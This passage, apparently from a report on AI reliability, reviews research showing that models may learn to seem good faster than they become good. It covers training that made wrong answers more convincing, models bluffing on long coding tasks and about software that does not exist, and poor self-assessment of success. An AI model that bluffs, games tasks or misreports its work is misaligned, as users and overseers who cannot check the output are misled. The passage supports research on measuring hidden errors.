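Evidence for the last row is weaker. Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong answers more convincing, but faults in their code make it unclear how often competent training does this. Greenblatt's impression is that models are learning to seem good faster than they are becoming good, especially on work that is hard to check. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, current models remain poor at recognising whether they have succeeded at a task, even though they succeed more often. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote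 a proposal to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Fixing visible errors might also change how a model behaves where nobody can check. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, suggests that models may have a general tendency to bluff, which would appear both in long coding tasks and in confident answers about a software tool that doesn't exist. If so, training that reduced bluffing in one place might reduce it elsewhere. According to the study, something else, such as the developer's priorities, could explain the pattern.

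Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to help a lot but not to solve the problem. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard to check as his own. But he thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree. He is particularly concerned about AI safety research, because developers could train models to excel at the easily measured work that improves their products without making them better at judging whether a safety argument is sound.

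Researchers could track hidden errors directly by giving each new model tasks with known answers and recording which mistakes users miss. For research tasks, they can repeat Kirgis and colleagues' method with newly written papers. But each test takes days of work from experts who have already spent months on the question.
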